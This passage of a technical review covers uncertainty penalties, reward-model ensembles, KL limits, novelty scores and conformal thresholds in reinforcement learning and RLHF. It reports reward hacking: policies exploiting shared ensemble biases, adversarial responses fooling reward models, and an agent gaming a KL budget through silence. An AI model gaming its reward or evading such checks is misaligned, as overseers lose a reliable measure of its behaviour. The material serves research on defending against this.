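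But policies still learned to produce features that every ensemble member overrated. A policy trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries optimized for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Summaries optimized for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

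Subtracting the members' disagreement didn't solve this. The mean usually performed as well, or nearly as well, as the more cautious rules. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

They also measured less overoptimization when they evaluated the policy with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data than with a separate language model that had not seen those data. A developer who checks a policy with a reward model trained on the same data may therefore miss the errors that the policy has learned to exploit.

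Afrin and Shihab's analysis shows why disagreement can be misleading here. Suppose each of J reward models makes errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. Then

variance of the ensemble's error = (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J,

average disagreement (as a variance) = (J − 1)(1 − ρ) / J.

With four independent models, the ensemble's error has a standard deviation of 0.50 and the disagreement between models is 0.87. If ρ, the correlation between the models' errors, rises to 0.56, the standard deviation of the error grows to 0.82 while the disagreement shrinks to 0.57, so the penalty falls as the ensemble becomes less reliable.

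No calculation on the scores alone can detect a bias that all four models share. If all four give long answers one extra point, their scores are exactly what they would be if long answers really were one point better. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence about quality.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer and larger reward models have similar weaknesses. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write responses that a target reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. The three targets were among the best-performing reward models of the time, and the largest had 340 billion parameters. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the new response to an ordinary one but human judges preferred the ordinary one. The success rates were 100%, 83% and 79%. One target gave high scores to responses that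 merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to text without punctuation.

A disagreement penalty might catch these responses, because the search looked for cases where two reward models disagreed. A policy trained against a penalized ensemble is instead rewarded for finding bad responses that all the members score highly. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such responses.

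They also measured how uncertainty relates to quality, using reward models trained on labels from a gold model. On ordinary responses the correlation was −0.05, so an uncertainty penalty would have been close to random noise. On the adversarial responses it was −0.70, so higher uncertainty usually went with lower quality. This suggests that very high disagreement is a useful warning even when small differences in disagreement mean little. However, the second correlation may overstate how well uncertainty predicts quality, because the attack was designed to produce responses with high disagreement and low quality.

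Afrin and Shihab compared ways of combining five evaluators on grade-school math problems, where a program can check the answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems. Always choosing a correct answer when there was one would have solved about 37% of the problems. The best single evaluator, chosen on separate data, solved 7.5%. The mean of all five solved 10.0%, and the mean with an uncertainty penalty solved 10.8%, which is one more problem than the mean alone. The five evaluators together did beat single evaluators on average, and they overrated the selected answers less. Only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so the comparison is weak evidence about stronger models.

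Recent training methods still rely on these estimates. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward when an ensemble's members disagree or when human annotators do. Annotator disagreement comes from outside the ensemble, so it could reveal some errors that all the members share. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest reward in an ensemble, which offers no protection if every member overrates the same response.

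### Staying close to an imitator

Developers commonly limit how far a language model can move from a base policy, a model trained to predict what people write. The limit is meant to keep the model from doing terrible things that people would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this protection can fail, because a base policy that is properly uncertain about what people would do can't rule out behavior they would in fact avoid.

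The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is the average of

ln(policy's probability / base policy's probability)

over the actions the policy takes. If people never take an action, a policy that takes it is infinitely far from their behavior. But if the imitator gives the action a probability of one in a thousand, always taking it costs only ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units (called nats).

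The theoretical argument uses an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of people's behavior and gives shorter explanations more weight. For every explanation, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, then predicts reward-maximizing behavior. Both fit all the data so far equally well. If the second explanation is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the first one's weight. After the event, a policy can behave as the second explanation predicts for a total penalty of about 14 nats, however long it continues.

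Cohen and Hutter's earlier safety theorem used a similar construction, a world that matches the real one until a new event and then gives no reward. That possibility made a pessimistic agent more careful, whereas here the possibility that people will suddenly act differently allows the policy to do the same.

More data helps very little. It can rule out explanations in which people change their behavior after events that have already occurred, but new events keep happening, and some are simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest future event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without bound. A safe limit on the KL divergence can therefore rise only extremely slowly as the imitator sees more data.

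They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model released in 2023. An agent played a teacher, with Mixtral as the student, and received more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. The agent's divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and silent exchanges were so short that many of them fit into one conversation.

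Most of the penalty came at the beginning. Once the conversation contained several silent turns, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little to the penalty. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behavior with a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the agent was probably further from human behavior than from Mixtral. Another language model rated plain Mixtral's conversations better than the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time.

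The experiment shows that a policy can exploit simple behavior to which an imitator assigns low probability. It does not test the whole theorem, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator. The theorem also concerns behavior that is simple to describe because it maximizes reward, whereas silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that keeping a language model closer to its base policy in offline training leads to more reward hacking later. The evidence is weak. The paper compares only three settings, and three results fall into any given order by chance one time in six. Its measure of hacking was also negative for most of the later training, which by the paper's definition means that true performance was doing better than the reward model's score.

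As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, developed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model predicts left with probability 0.9 and right with 0.1, and another predicts 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator goes left with probability 0.6 and right with 0.1, and with the remaining probability of 0.3 it asks for help. If the set contains the true model and the person would never take some action, that action gets probability zero, and no finite KL budget allows it.

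The drawback is that the agent sometimes has to stop and ask, although the probability of asking eventually falls toward zero. The ideal version is also impossible to compute. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble may be a step toward it, but they are reluctant to endorse using one where a catastrophe could happen unless there is a strong argument that its members cover all the important possibilities.

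### Changing the uncertainty but not the prediction

A small change to an input can also corrupt an uncertainty estimate directly. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) reports that such changes severely damaged several popular estimators without changing any prediction. The changes were small even compared with those in ordinary adversarial attacks, which try to make a model predict the wrong answer.

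*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) focuses on attacks that make a model overconfident, particularly about wrong predictions and out-of-distribution inputs. These are the cases an uncertainty penalty most needs to catch. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) notes that users may not notice such an attack because the predicted labels stay the same. It examines whether training on deliberately altered inputs, a standard defense against ordinary attacks, also helps against these.

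These attacks alter the input directly, whereas a policy can influence it only through its actions. But a policy that writes long texts or sets many motor commands can change the input in many ways, and training rewards any change that lowers the penalty. The attacks show that low-uncertainty versions of bad inputs exist close to the originals, but not how often ordinary training would find them.

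### Searching less and checking more

The simplest defense is to optimize less. Choosing the best of 10 responses is less likely to select one because of an error in the estimate than choosing the best of 12,500, and Coste and colleagues' small penalty for moving away from the starting policy had a similar effect. But optimizing less also yields fewer real improvements. Cohen and colleagues' experiment shows that a limit that looks small for each word can still allow a large change over a whole conversation, so they recommend tracking the total divergence.

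Developers can also collect new data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy searches for a model's blind spots and suggests gathering more real data where the model is uncertain. But that rule wouldn't collect data in a blind spot where the uncertainty estimate is low. It is safer to check the actions the policy has come to prefer, including those with a low penalty.

Gleave and Irving's results are also a reason not to rely on disagreement to choose new data. They selected 4,096 comparisons for labeling, either by the disagreement among their ensemble's members or by a related method, and neither method improved accuracy significantly more than choosing at random.

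Bukharin and colleagues instead added about 1,000 adversarial responses found by their attack to the training data as examples of bad answers, retrained the reward model, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. Training was also more stable than with an ensemble's mean or its mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The procedure took three times as much computing time. Adding many more adversarial examples made results worse, possibly because the examples were too similar.

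For a language model, collecting new data usually means asking someone to compare two answers, and reading a bad one is rarely dangerous. The hospital can't test dose B in the same way. Coste and colleagues leave open whether ensembles would bring similar gains when the reward models are regularly retrained on new human judgments.

A third defense is to make the ensemble members more varied. Eisenstein and colleagues got better results by pretraining members separately, but this takes a lot of compute. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a design that needs less, in which several small networks score responses using the same pretrained model's internal representation. During training, a penalty keeps each small network close to its random starting weights so that their predictions remain different. But if the shared representation leaves out something important about a response, none of the small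 networks can recover it.

Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four evaluators was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. If the errors all had the same variance, that would imply an average correlation of about 0.56, and adding more equally correlated evaluators could not raise the equivalent number above 1.8.

They also propose a way to use outside evidence of quality to calculate an upper bound on the error that search can exploit, including the part all the evaluators share. On the math problems, with 80 pairs of answers, the bound was valid but too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs.

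## Whether distance and novelty scores do better

Ensembles can't flag an unfamiliar action when all their members agree on it, and a policy trained against them tends to find such actions. The alternative is to measure how far an action lies from the recorded ones. In the drug example, every record has x₂ = 0, so a patient with x₂ = 3 is 3 units away from all of them, even if every network predicts the same harmless outcome. These scores are often good at recognizing unfamiliar inputs, but they can be poor at ranking predictions by their error. They also depend on how someone chooses to define closeness.

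### Uncertainty that grows with distance

A Gaussian process is the textbook model with this property. It starts from a probability distribution over whole functions, then updates it to fit the data. A formula called the kernel, k(x, x′), specifies how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. If the outcomes contain no noise, the variance of the prediction at a new input x is

k(x, x) − k(x, X) · K⁻¹ · k(X, x).

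X stands for the recorded inputs, and K is the table of kernel values between every pair of them. The first term is the prior variance, which is the variance before seeing any data. The second is how much the data reduce that variance. The recorded outcomes don't appear in the formula.

A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−distance² / 2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ sets how far each record's influence reaches. Suppose the only recorded patient received no drug but otherwise matches the new patient. At a dose d, the variance is then 1 − exp(−d² / ℓ²). With ℓ = 1, the standard deviation is 0.47 at a dose of 0.5, 0.80 at 1 and 0.99 at 2. At higher doses it stays at about 1, its prior value, because the record has almost no influence there.

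A Gaussian process can also detect a gap between familiar actions. In the steering example, drivers swerve to −1 or 1 and would crash at 0. With ℓ = 0.5 and one record of each swerve, the variance is zero for both swerves and 0.96 for driving straight ahead. Foong and colleagues proved that dropout in a network with one hidden layer cannot produce this pattern. With ℓ = 2, however, the Gaussian process's variance at 0 is only 0.03.

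Designers usually choose the ℓ that makes the recorded outcomes most probable. This doesn't work for a feature that never varies, because every length scale for that feature fits the records equally well. They also can't use the usual fix of dividing the feature by its standard deviation, which is zero. The uncertainty estimate also depends on the feature's unit. If a dose of 3 milligrams becomes 0.003 grams and ℓ stays at 1, the predicted standard deviation falls from about 1 to 0.003.

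The penalty also depends on the kernel. With the RBF kernel, doses of 3 and 30 get almost the same penalty, although the error at 30 is ten times larger. With a linear kernel, the uncertainty grows in proportion to the dose, but it is zero for a patient whose x₁ is far outside the recorded range, because the records already determine the weight on x₁. Zero uncertainty is correct there only if the true relationship is linear.

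### Keeping distances inside a network

Distances between raw inputs are often a poor measure of how similar the inputs are. Moving a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes most of its pixel values but not what it shows. Many methods therefore measure the distance between features, here the outputs of a network's last hidden layer. But nothing in training makes the network preserve information that doesn't help with its task, so it may map new inputs onto the features of familiar ones, which researchers call feature collapse. In the drug example, weight decay can remove x₂ from the features completely, and the distance between a treated and an untreated patient is then zero.

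In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. A standard distance score rated a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, try to prevent feature collapse by limiting how much a network can shrink or stretch distances. For any two inputs, their method, SNGP, aims for

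L₁ · (input distance) ≤ feature distance ≤ L₂ · (input distance),

where L₁ is greater than zero. The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper limit stops trivial differences from becoming large ones.

SNGP works with residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. If the corrections for any two inputs differ by at most a fraction α of the distance between those inputs, the layer's outputs are at least 1 − α times as far apart as the inputs. After each training step, spectral normalization estimates how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector and scales the weights down if the stretch exceeds a limit. An approximate Gaussian process replaces the output layer.

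The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With α = 0.5 and 11 residual layers, one distance could shrink about 2,000-fold while another grows 86-fold. Still, SNGP did well when Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and measured how well they detected photographs of house numbers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, SNGP scored 0.990, an ensemble of ten networks 0.964 and a single ordinary network 0.781. On distorted images, SNGP's calibration error was 0.090, compared with 0.087 for the ensemble and 0.153 for the single network. SNGP took about a sixth of the ensemble's time per image. Without spectral normalization, its calibration error rose to 0.175, so the Gaussian process output layer wasn't enough by itself.

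*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) uses a simpler method. It keeps spectral normalization but trains an ordinary classifier, then fits one bell curve per class to the features of the training data. If a new input's features fall where these curves are low, the method reports high epistemic uncertainty. It uses the classifier's own probabilities to measure aleatoric uncertainty. The paper reports results on par with deep ensembles. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) combines a similar constraint with another approximate Gaussian process, and reports that this combination beat other single-network methods at telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers.

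### Recognizing novelty without recognizing error

A penalty also needs to be larger where predictions are worse. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, using images that became gradually less like the training data. The table shows how often each method was more uncertain about a wrong prediction than a correct one, where guessing would give 0.5. The street scenes require a prediction for every pixel, and the simulated ones get darker and rainier.

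| Method | Distorted CIFAR-10 | Distorted street photographs | Simulated street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network's own probabilities | 0.782 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| Feature density | 0.673 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

Feature density, the method of *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, did worst on two of the three and only marginally better than another density method on the street photographs. On the simulated scenes, it assigned slightly more uncertainty to correct predictions than to wrong ones. Yet methods of this kind had been competitive at detecting unfamiliar images. Postels and colleagues explain that features also contain information irrelevant to whether a prediction is right. For example, a car in an unusual color may be far from the training data but still easy to recognize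 as a car.

SNGP was the only distance-based method tested that computes its uncertainty from the predicted probabilities, which may be why it did better than the others, but it was no better than the single network on the simulated scenes. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a later paper on SNGP, recommends giving equal importance to an input's distance from the training data and its distance from the boundary between classes.

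Stronger constraints on distances didn't reliably make the uncertainty estimates more accurate either. Postels and colleagues suspect that the usual straight-line distance isn't meaningful for images.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) scores novelty without computing a distance. It uses a target network, whose random weights never change, and a predictor, which trains on the recorded states and actions to reproduce the target's outputs. The novelty score is

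b(s, a) = ‖predictor(s, a) − target(s, a)‖².

On familiar inputs, the predictor has learned the right outputs and the score is small. Elsewhere it has to extrapolate a random function, much as ensemble members do with Osband and colleagues' random priors. Subtracting b from the recorded rewards would achieve little, since b is close to zero for every recorded action. Offline methods therefore subtract it from the value of the policy's next action, a′:

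r + γ · (Q(s′, a′) − λ · b(s′, a′)).

In an early test, *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (2021) found that RND could not distinguish recorded actions from others in tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the force of a motor. It instead used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to restore it, with the restoration error as the novelty score.

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* and got the opposite result. On data for Walker2d, RND separated recorded actions from random and slightly altered ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 Q-networks. They noticed that the predictor in the earlier paper's code had two fewer layers than the target, which could prevent it from learning the target even on familiar data. They couldn't confirm that this caused the difference, because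 the earlier paper didn't list its final settings.

RND still produced poor policies. To find out why, Nikulin and colleagues removed the Q-networks and trained the policy mainly to minimize the novelty score. Such a policy should imitate the recorded actions, since they have the lowest scores. But in most versions the policy's actions still scored far too high, and in some cases the policy moved away from the recorded actions.

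The problem was how the action entered the target network. The usual design joins the state and the action into one input. In a small example with two-dimensional actions, the slope of the resulting novelty score pointed toward familiar actions only when the policy was already close to them. Nikulin and colleagues instead fed the action through the main network and used the state to rescale and shift its hidden units, a technique called FiLM. The slope then pointed toward familiar actions from everywhere, and the policy could follow it. So a penalty can identify unfamiliar actions correctly and still fail because its slope doesn't lead the policy back to familiar ones.

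With this change, RND averaged 85.2 on the 18 D4RL datasets that An and colleagues had used. EDAC had the same average, but it used up to 50 Q-networks while RND used two. In the ant mazes, RND averaged 76.6, below the 83.6 of MSG, which used 64 independent networks, but well above IQL's 63.0. RND's results there were erratic. On one medium maze, four training runs averaged 65.5 with a standard deviation of 35.7.

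The average score across six datasets also depended on how the predictor combined the state and the action, ranging from 67.3 to 99.9. Nikulin and colleagues chose the best design by comparing policies in the simulator. An agent that can't experiment safely couldn't make that comparison.

*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) uses several random targets instead of one and reports higher and steadier scores. On one Hopper dataset, its method scored 32.7, compared with 19.6 for ordinary RND. But the 19.6 came from another group's experiments, and Nikulin and colleagues had reported 31.3 for ordinary RND on the same dataset, so most of the apparent gain there may come from differences between the two groups' runs.

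### When the predictor guesses the random function

RND can also miss unfamiliar inputs altogether. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, trained it on points arranged in a ring. The score was high in parts of the area outside the ring, as it should be, but in the empty middle it was about as low as on the training points. The predictor was not trained on any points from the middle, but it could extrapolate the target's values there from the surrounding points.

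They show that, for very wide networks with many outputs, the score approaches

k(x, x) − 2A · k(X, x) + A · K · Aᵀ.

The kernel k describes how the random target varies. A contains the weights the predictor gives to the target's values at the recorded inputs when it estimates the target's value at x. If those weights are optimal for k, the expression reduces to the Gaussian process variance. The score therefore measures how hard the random target is to guess from the data. That depends partly on the design of the two networks, which often share an architecture.

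Jeong and colleagues replace the target network with random cosine waves and let the designer set how fast they vary. Faster waves are harder to extrapolate, so the score rises sooner as an input moves away from the data. Jeong and colleagues report better novelty detection and better policies on offline robot tasks, video games and robotic manipulation. But the speed of the waves acts like the length scale ℓ. The predictor can predict waves that vary too slowly across a gap in the data, while waves that vary too fast make even a small, harmless step away from the data look novel.

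### The link between novelty scores and ensembles

Novelty scores are closely related to ensemble variance, so they may not provide independent evidence that could catch an ensemble's mistakes. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, for infinitely wide networks with the same architecture, half of RND's expected squared error equals the variance of a deep ensemble. The factor of one half appears because the predictor and the target each start from random weights and contribute equally to the error.

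The result also applies to a predictor with several outputs. With K outputs, half the average squared error has the same distribution as the variance across K + 1 separate networks. One RND model with 100 outputs should therefore be as informative as an ensemble of 101 networks, with far less computation.

It also means that RND shares the ensemble's weaknesses. In the drug example, the predictor's weight on x₂ keeps its random starting value, as the ensemble members' weights did. If the predictor's and the target's weights both start with a standard deviation of 0.1, the typical RND error at x₂ = 3 is about 0.42, far below the real error of 30. RND does hold up better under weight decay, which shrinks the predictor's weight but not the target's. The typical RND error only falls to 0.3, whereas the ensemble's disagreement fell to 0.002.

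Zanger and colleagues also change the target function so that RND's errors follow the exact Bayesian posterior of an infinitely wide network. In an experiment with ten training points, the differences between RND and ensembles shrank as the networks got wider. They leave open how closely RND and ensembles agree in networks of ordinary width, which learn features from the data.

### Unfamiliar and wrong are different properties

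Distance scores, RND and wide ensembles can all give the same uncertainty whether the model's predictions are right or wrong. Predictions about an unfamiliar action may be accurate if it follows a pattern that the agent has learned correctly, and predictions about a familiar-looking action may be wrong if a small difference matters. Both happened in the Hopper rollout that Lu and colleagues examined.

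Li and colleagues make a related objection to the methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Some of these methods measure whether an input's features are far from the training features, and others measure whether the classifier is uncertain about the label. Neither measurement establishes whether the input comes from a different distribution. A classifier can be uncertain about a photograph that shows two familiar objects, while an object of an unknown kind can fit one of the known classes perfectly.

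To find out how much information the features contain, researchers trained a separate classifier to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, using features from both. A real detector doesn't have this advantage, because nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar images will look like. The classifier still made mistakes, so the features lacked some of the necessary information. This unavoidable error was above 5% on a difficult test, even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data.

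Much of the remaining error came from features irrelevant to the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in feature space, a standard distance score improved by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one kind of unfamiliar image made the score worse on others. A hospital has the same problem if it doesn't know which unrecorded property of a treatment will matter.

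The scores often missed unfamiliar inputs. When thresholds for 14 image classifiers were set so that 95% of familiar images passed, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed, on average, if the score was based on the classifier's outputs. For a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the pass rate was above 92% on each of two unfamiliar datasets.

More data didn't necessarily help. Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian classifier on three classes and tested it on other classes. As they added training examples, the classifier became more certain of its weights and worse at detecting those other classes. For the hospital, this suggests that thousands more records of dose A could lower the estimated uncertainty of dose B without providing any evidence about dose B.

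Estimating how common an input is in the training data doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centered on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow an equally wide curve centered on 2. If you rank inputs by their probability under the correct curve for familiar data, an unfamiliar input ranks as more unusual than a familiar one about 85% of the time. If you instead use a curve centered far to the left of 0, the figure rises to 92%, even though that curve fits the familiar data badly. In experiments with images, Li and colleagues likewise found that better models of the familiar data were sometimes worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

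### What a detector can learn

Detection also has theoretical limits. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) treats detection as a learning problem in which some test inputs may come from classes absent from the training data. It gives a necessary condition for learning to be possible and proves that in several settings no algorithm can succeed. This can happen when new and familiar inputs overlap. If dangerous new patients have exactly the same measurements as some recorded patients, any rule that flags the new patients also flags those recorded ones.

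These results don't rule out detection in general. Fang also shows that some of the conditions behind the impossibility theorems may fail in practice, and describes practical cases where learning is possible. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) turn several of the negative results into positive ones by relaxing the definition of learning. The strict definition requires a single amount of data to be enough for every distribution the detector might face, while the weaker one lets the amount depend on the distribution. They provide algorithms for every case they prove learnable. Under the weaker definition, a hospital that doesn't know the distribution may not know whether it has enough records.

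Designers can also supply examples of unfamiliar inputs during training, but these help only if they resemble the ones the classifier meets later. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else." It correctly rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. In another experiment, they trained a classifier to be unsure about a broad set of outliers. Its accuracy on shifted images of familiar classes then fell by more than 10%.

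### When false alarms are acceptable

A safety penalty doesn't have to distinguish harmless novelty from dangerous novelty if rejecting both does little enough harm. Liu and colleagues support this caution with a worst-case argument. If the truth outside the training data could be anything, including whatever makes the model's prediction look worst, the best strategy is to use the model's prediction on familiar inputs and give every answer equal probability on unfamiliar ones. For example, if an input has a 20% chance of being familiar and the model gives one of two answers a 99% probability, the best probability to state for that answer is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.5, or about 60%. For an agent choosing actions, the equivalent is to assume that unfamiliar actions have the worst possible value, as MOReL does with its HALT state.

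In the example of the two doses, accepting the fatal dose is fifteen times as bad as rejecting a harmless one. Rejecting every unfamiliar dose can therefore be the better policy for a hospital, even if most of those doses are harmless.

This justifies rejecting unfamiliar actions that would have been safe, but it answers only part of the objection, because most of the failures that Li and colleagues counted were unfamiliar inputs that passed as familiar. A stricter threshold would catch more of them, but it would also reject more familiar inputs. Conformal prediction can control how many familiar inputs a threshold rejects, but not how many unfamiliar ones it misses. Where features have collapsed completely, no threshold can separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

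False alarms also become more common as the number of measurements grows. Suppose each patient has 50 independent measurements, each with a 99% chance of falling in its usual range. About 40% of ordinary patients will then have at least one unusual measurement. If the agent treats all these patients as unfamiliar, it will often have to fall back on a default treatment or a doctor.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to reduce false alarms in *Beyond Penalization*. Their method, DOSER, trains a diffusion model to remove noise from recorded actions. To test an action, DOSER adds noise to it and uses the model to restore the original. A large restoration error marks the action as unfamiliar. Wang, Zhou and colleagues prefer diffusion models to autoencoders, which can blend several distinct habits into an average. In the steering example, that average would be driving straight into the obstacle.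 Li and colleagues found that a diffusion model failed badly at detecting unfamiliar images, but detecting unfamiliar actions may be easier because an action often consists of only a few numbers.

DOSER then uses a dynamics model to predict the state an unfamiliar action leads to. If that state is familiar and at least as valuable as the one that follows the best recorded action, training pulls the unfamiliar action's value toward the best recorded action's value plus a bonus. Otherwise, training pulls it toward the lowest possible value. Wang and colleagues report that DOSER outperforms earlier methods on D4RL, especially when the recorded behavior was poor.

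But the dynamics model learned from the same records as the rest of the system. If it wrongly predicts that patients recover after dose B, DOSER will reward the agent for choosing that dose even if the detector correctly flags it as unfamiliar.

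## Setting the penalty and deciding when to block

The agent may still give dose B after a score marks it as unfamiliar, so someone has to choose the penalty weight λ or a threshold above which the agent rejects an action. The recorded data help less with this choice than one might expect. Uncertainty estimates have prevented accidents in tests on robots and in games, but most of those tests stayed close to the training conditions, and the agent usually had a safe alternative.

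### What a large λ costs

In the two-dose example, an agent that estimates B's uncertainty at only 1 rejects B only if λ is above 14. With λ = 15, A scores 5 − 15 × 0.5 = −2.5 and B scores 12 − 15 × 1 = −3, so the agent chooses A by a narrow margin.

Suppose there is also a dose C with a true value of 11, which the agent estimates correctly, also with an uncertainty of 1. C scores −4, so the agent prefers A, and each patient does 6 points worse than on C. At this λ, every action with an uncertainty of 1 is penalized by 15 points and beats A only if its estimated value is more than 7.5 points higher. If the agent had estimated B's uncertainty at 8, λ = 1 would have been enough to reject B, and C would have beaten A with an estimated value just over half a point higher.

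A large λ can also make the agent avoid familiar actions. With λ = 15, even A has a negative score. If the agent has the option of doing nothing, which has a value of 0 with no uncertainty, it will choose that over A, even though thousands of records support A's value of 5.

The size of the penalty had a similar effect on a walking robot. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, an earlier version of the paper that adapted MOPO to physical robots, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained policies for the four-legged ANYmal D. They subtracted λ times the variance of an ensemble's predictions from the reward. A λ of 1 worked well. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the learned model, but under the true dynamics the robot hit things or failed to walk. With λ at 2 or above, the robot often stood still or made small, useless movements.

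### Choosing λ without a trial run

A designer who can't try the policy in the world can still compute its return in the learned model, with or without the penalty. Neither return helps to choose the penalty weight λ, because both would lead the designer to the smallest value. Raising λ lowers the penalized return of every policy, including the best one, and training without a penalty is meant to maximize the unpenalized return. On ANYmal D, a designer who trusted the imagined rewards would have picked a policy that couldn't make the robot walk.

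Held-out records don't settle the matter either, because they don't cover what the new policy will do. The remaining option is to measure the real return, which benchmark studies can do because their robots are simulated. Lu and colleagues nearly doubled MOPO's average score through tuning, which was possible only because failed attempts did no harm. Li, Krause and Hutter acknowledge that their method depends on careful tuning and that λ may need adjusting for each task.

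Lu and colleagues' automatic rule keeps the average penalty on the recorded data near 1. It needs no trial runs and makes λ independent of the units of the uncertainty estimate. If A's uncertainty of 0.5 is typical of the hospital's records, the rule sets λ to 2, and A scores 4. But B scores 10 if its estimated uncertainty is 1. The rule works if B's estimated uncertainty is 8, because B then scores −4.

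### Recalibrating a dynamics model

Recalibration leaves λ alone and corrects the uncertainty estimate. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to dynamics models that predict a probability distribution for the next state. For every probability p, such a model gives a level that the outcome should fall below with probability p. The method checks these levels on held-out records:

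1. For each record, find the p at which the real outcome fell in the predicted distribution.
2. For each p, compute the fraction of records whose outcome fell at or below the predicted level.
3. Fit a curve R that converts p into this fraction.
4. Replace every p in the model's predictions with R(p).

Suppose the model predicts bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2. About 21% of outcomes then fall below the model's predicted 5th percentile, so R(0.05) is about 0.21. The correction widens the predicted curves to a standard deviation of 2.

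The correction depends only on p, not on the state or action. If two actions have the same predicted distribution before recalibration, they still do afterwards, even if one has a thousand records and the other has none. In the bell curve example, recalibration doubles every spread, which has the same effect on a penalty as doubling λ. With uncertainties of 1 for A and 2 for B, the λ needed to reject B falls from 14 to 7, but each unit of λ now penalizes dose C twice as much.

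Recalibration did improve results in Malik and colleagues' experiments. One agent ordered perishable goods for a simulated store, with demand taken from an Ecuadorian supermarket chain's sales records. It lost a point for every unit that spoiled and every unit of demand it couldn't meet. In a three-month test on 100 products, recalibration cut the total loss by 18%, from 20,506 to 16,793. The recalibrated agent wasted more than twice as much but ran short about half as often. On HalfCheetah, a recalibrated agent needed half as many samples as the previous leading method.

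Neither agent had the hospital's problem. The HalfCheetah agent collected new data in every round and recalibrated on them, so the correction reflected its current policy's behavior. In the store, demand did not depend on the agent's orders, so changing the ordering policy didn't make the forecasts less reliable.

### A threshold with a guarantee

The thresholds that conformal prediction sets come with a guaranteed error rate. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, describe a fast version called split conformal prediction:

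1. Train a model on part of the data.
2. Measure the size of its errors on n other records and sort them.
3. Take the error at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new case, predict the interval that extends this far on either side of the model's estimate.

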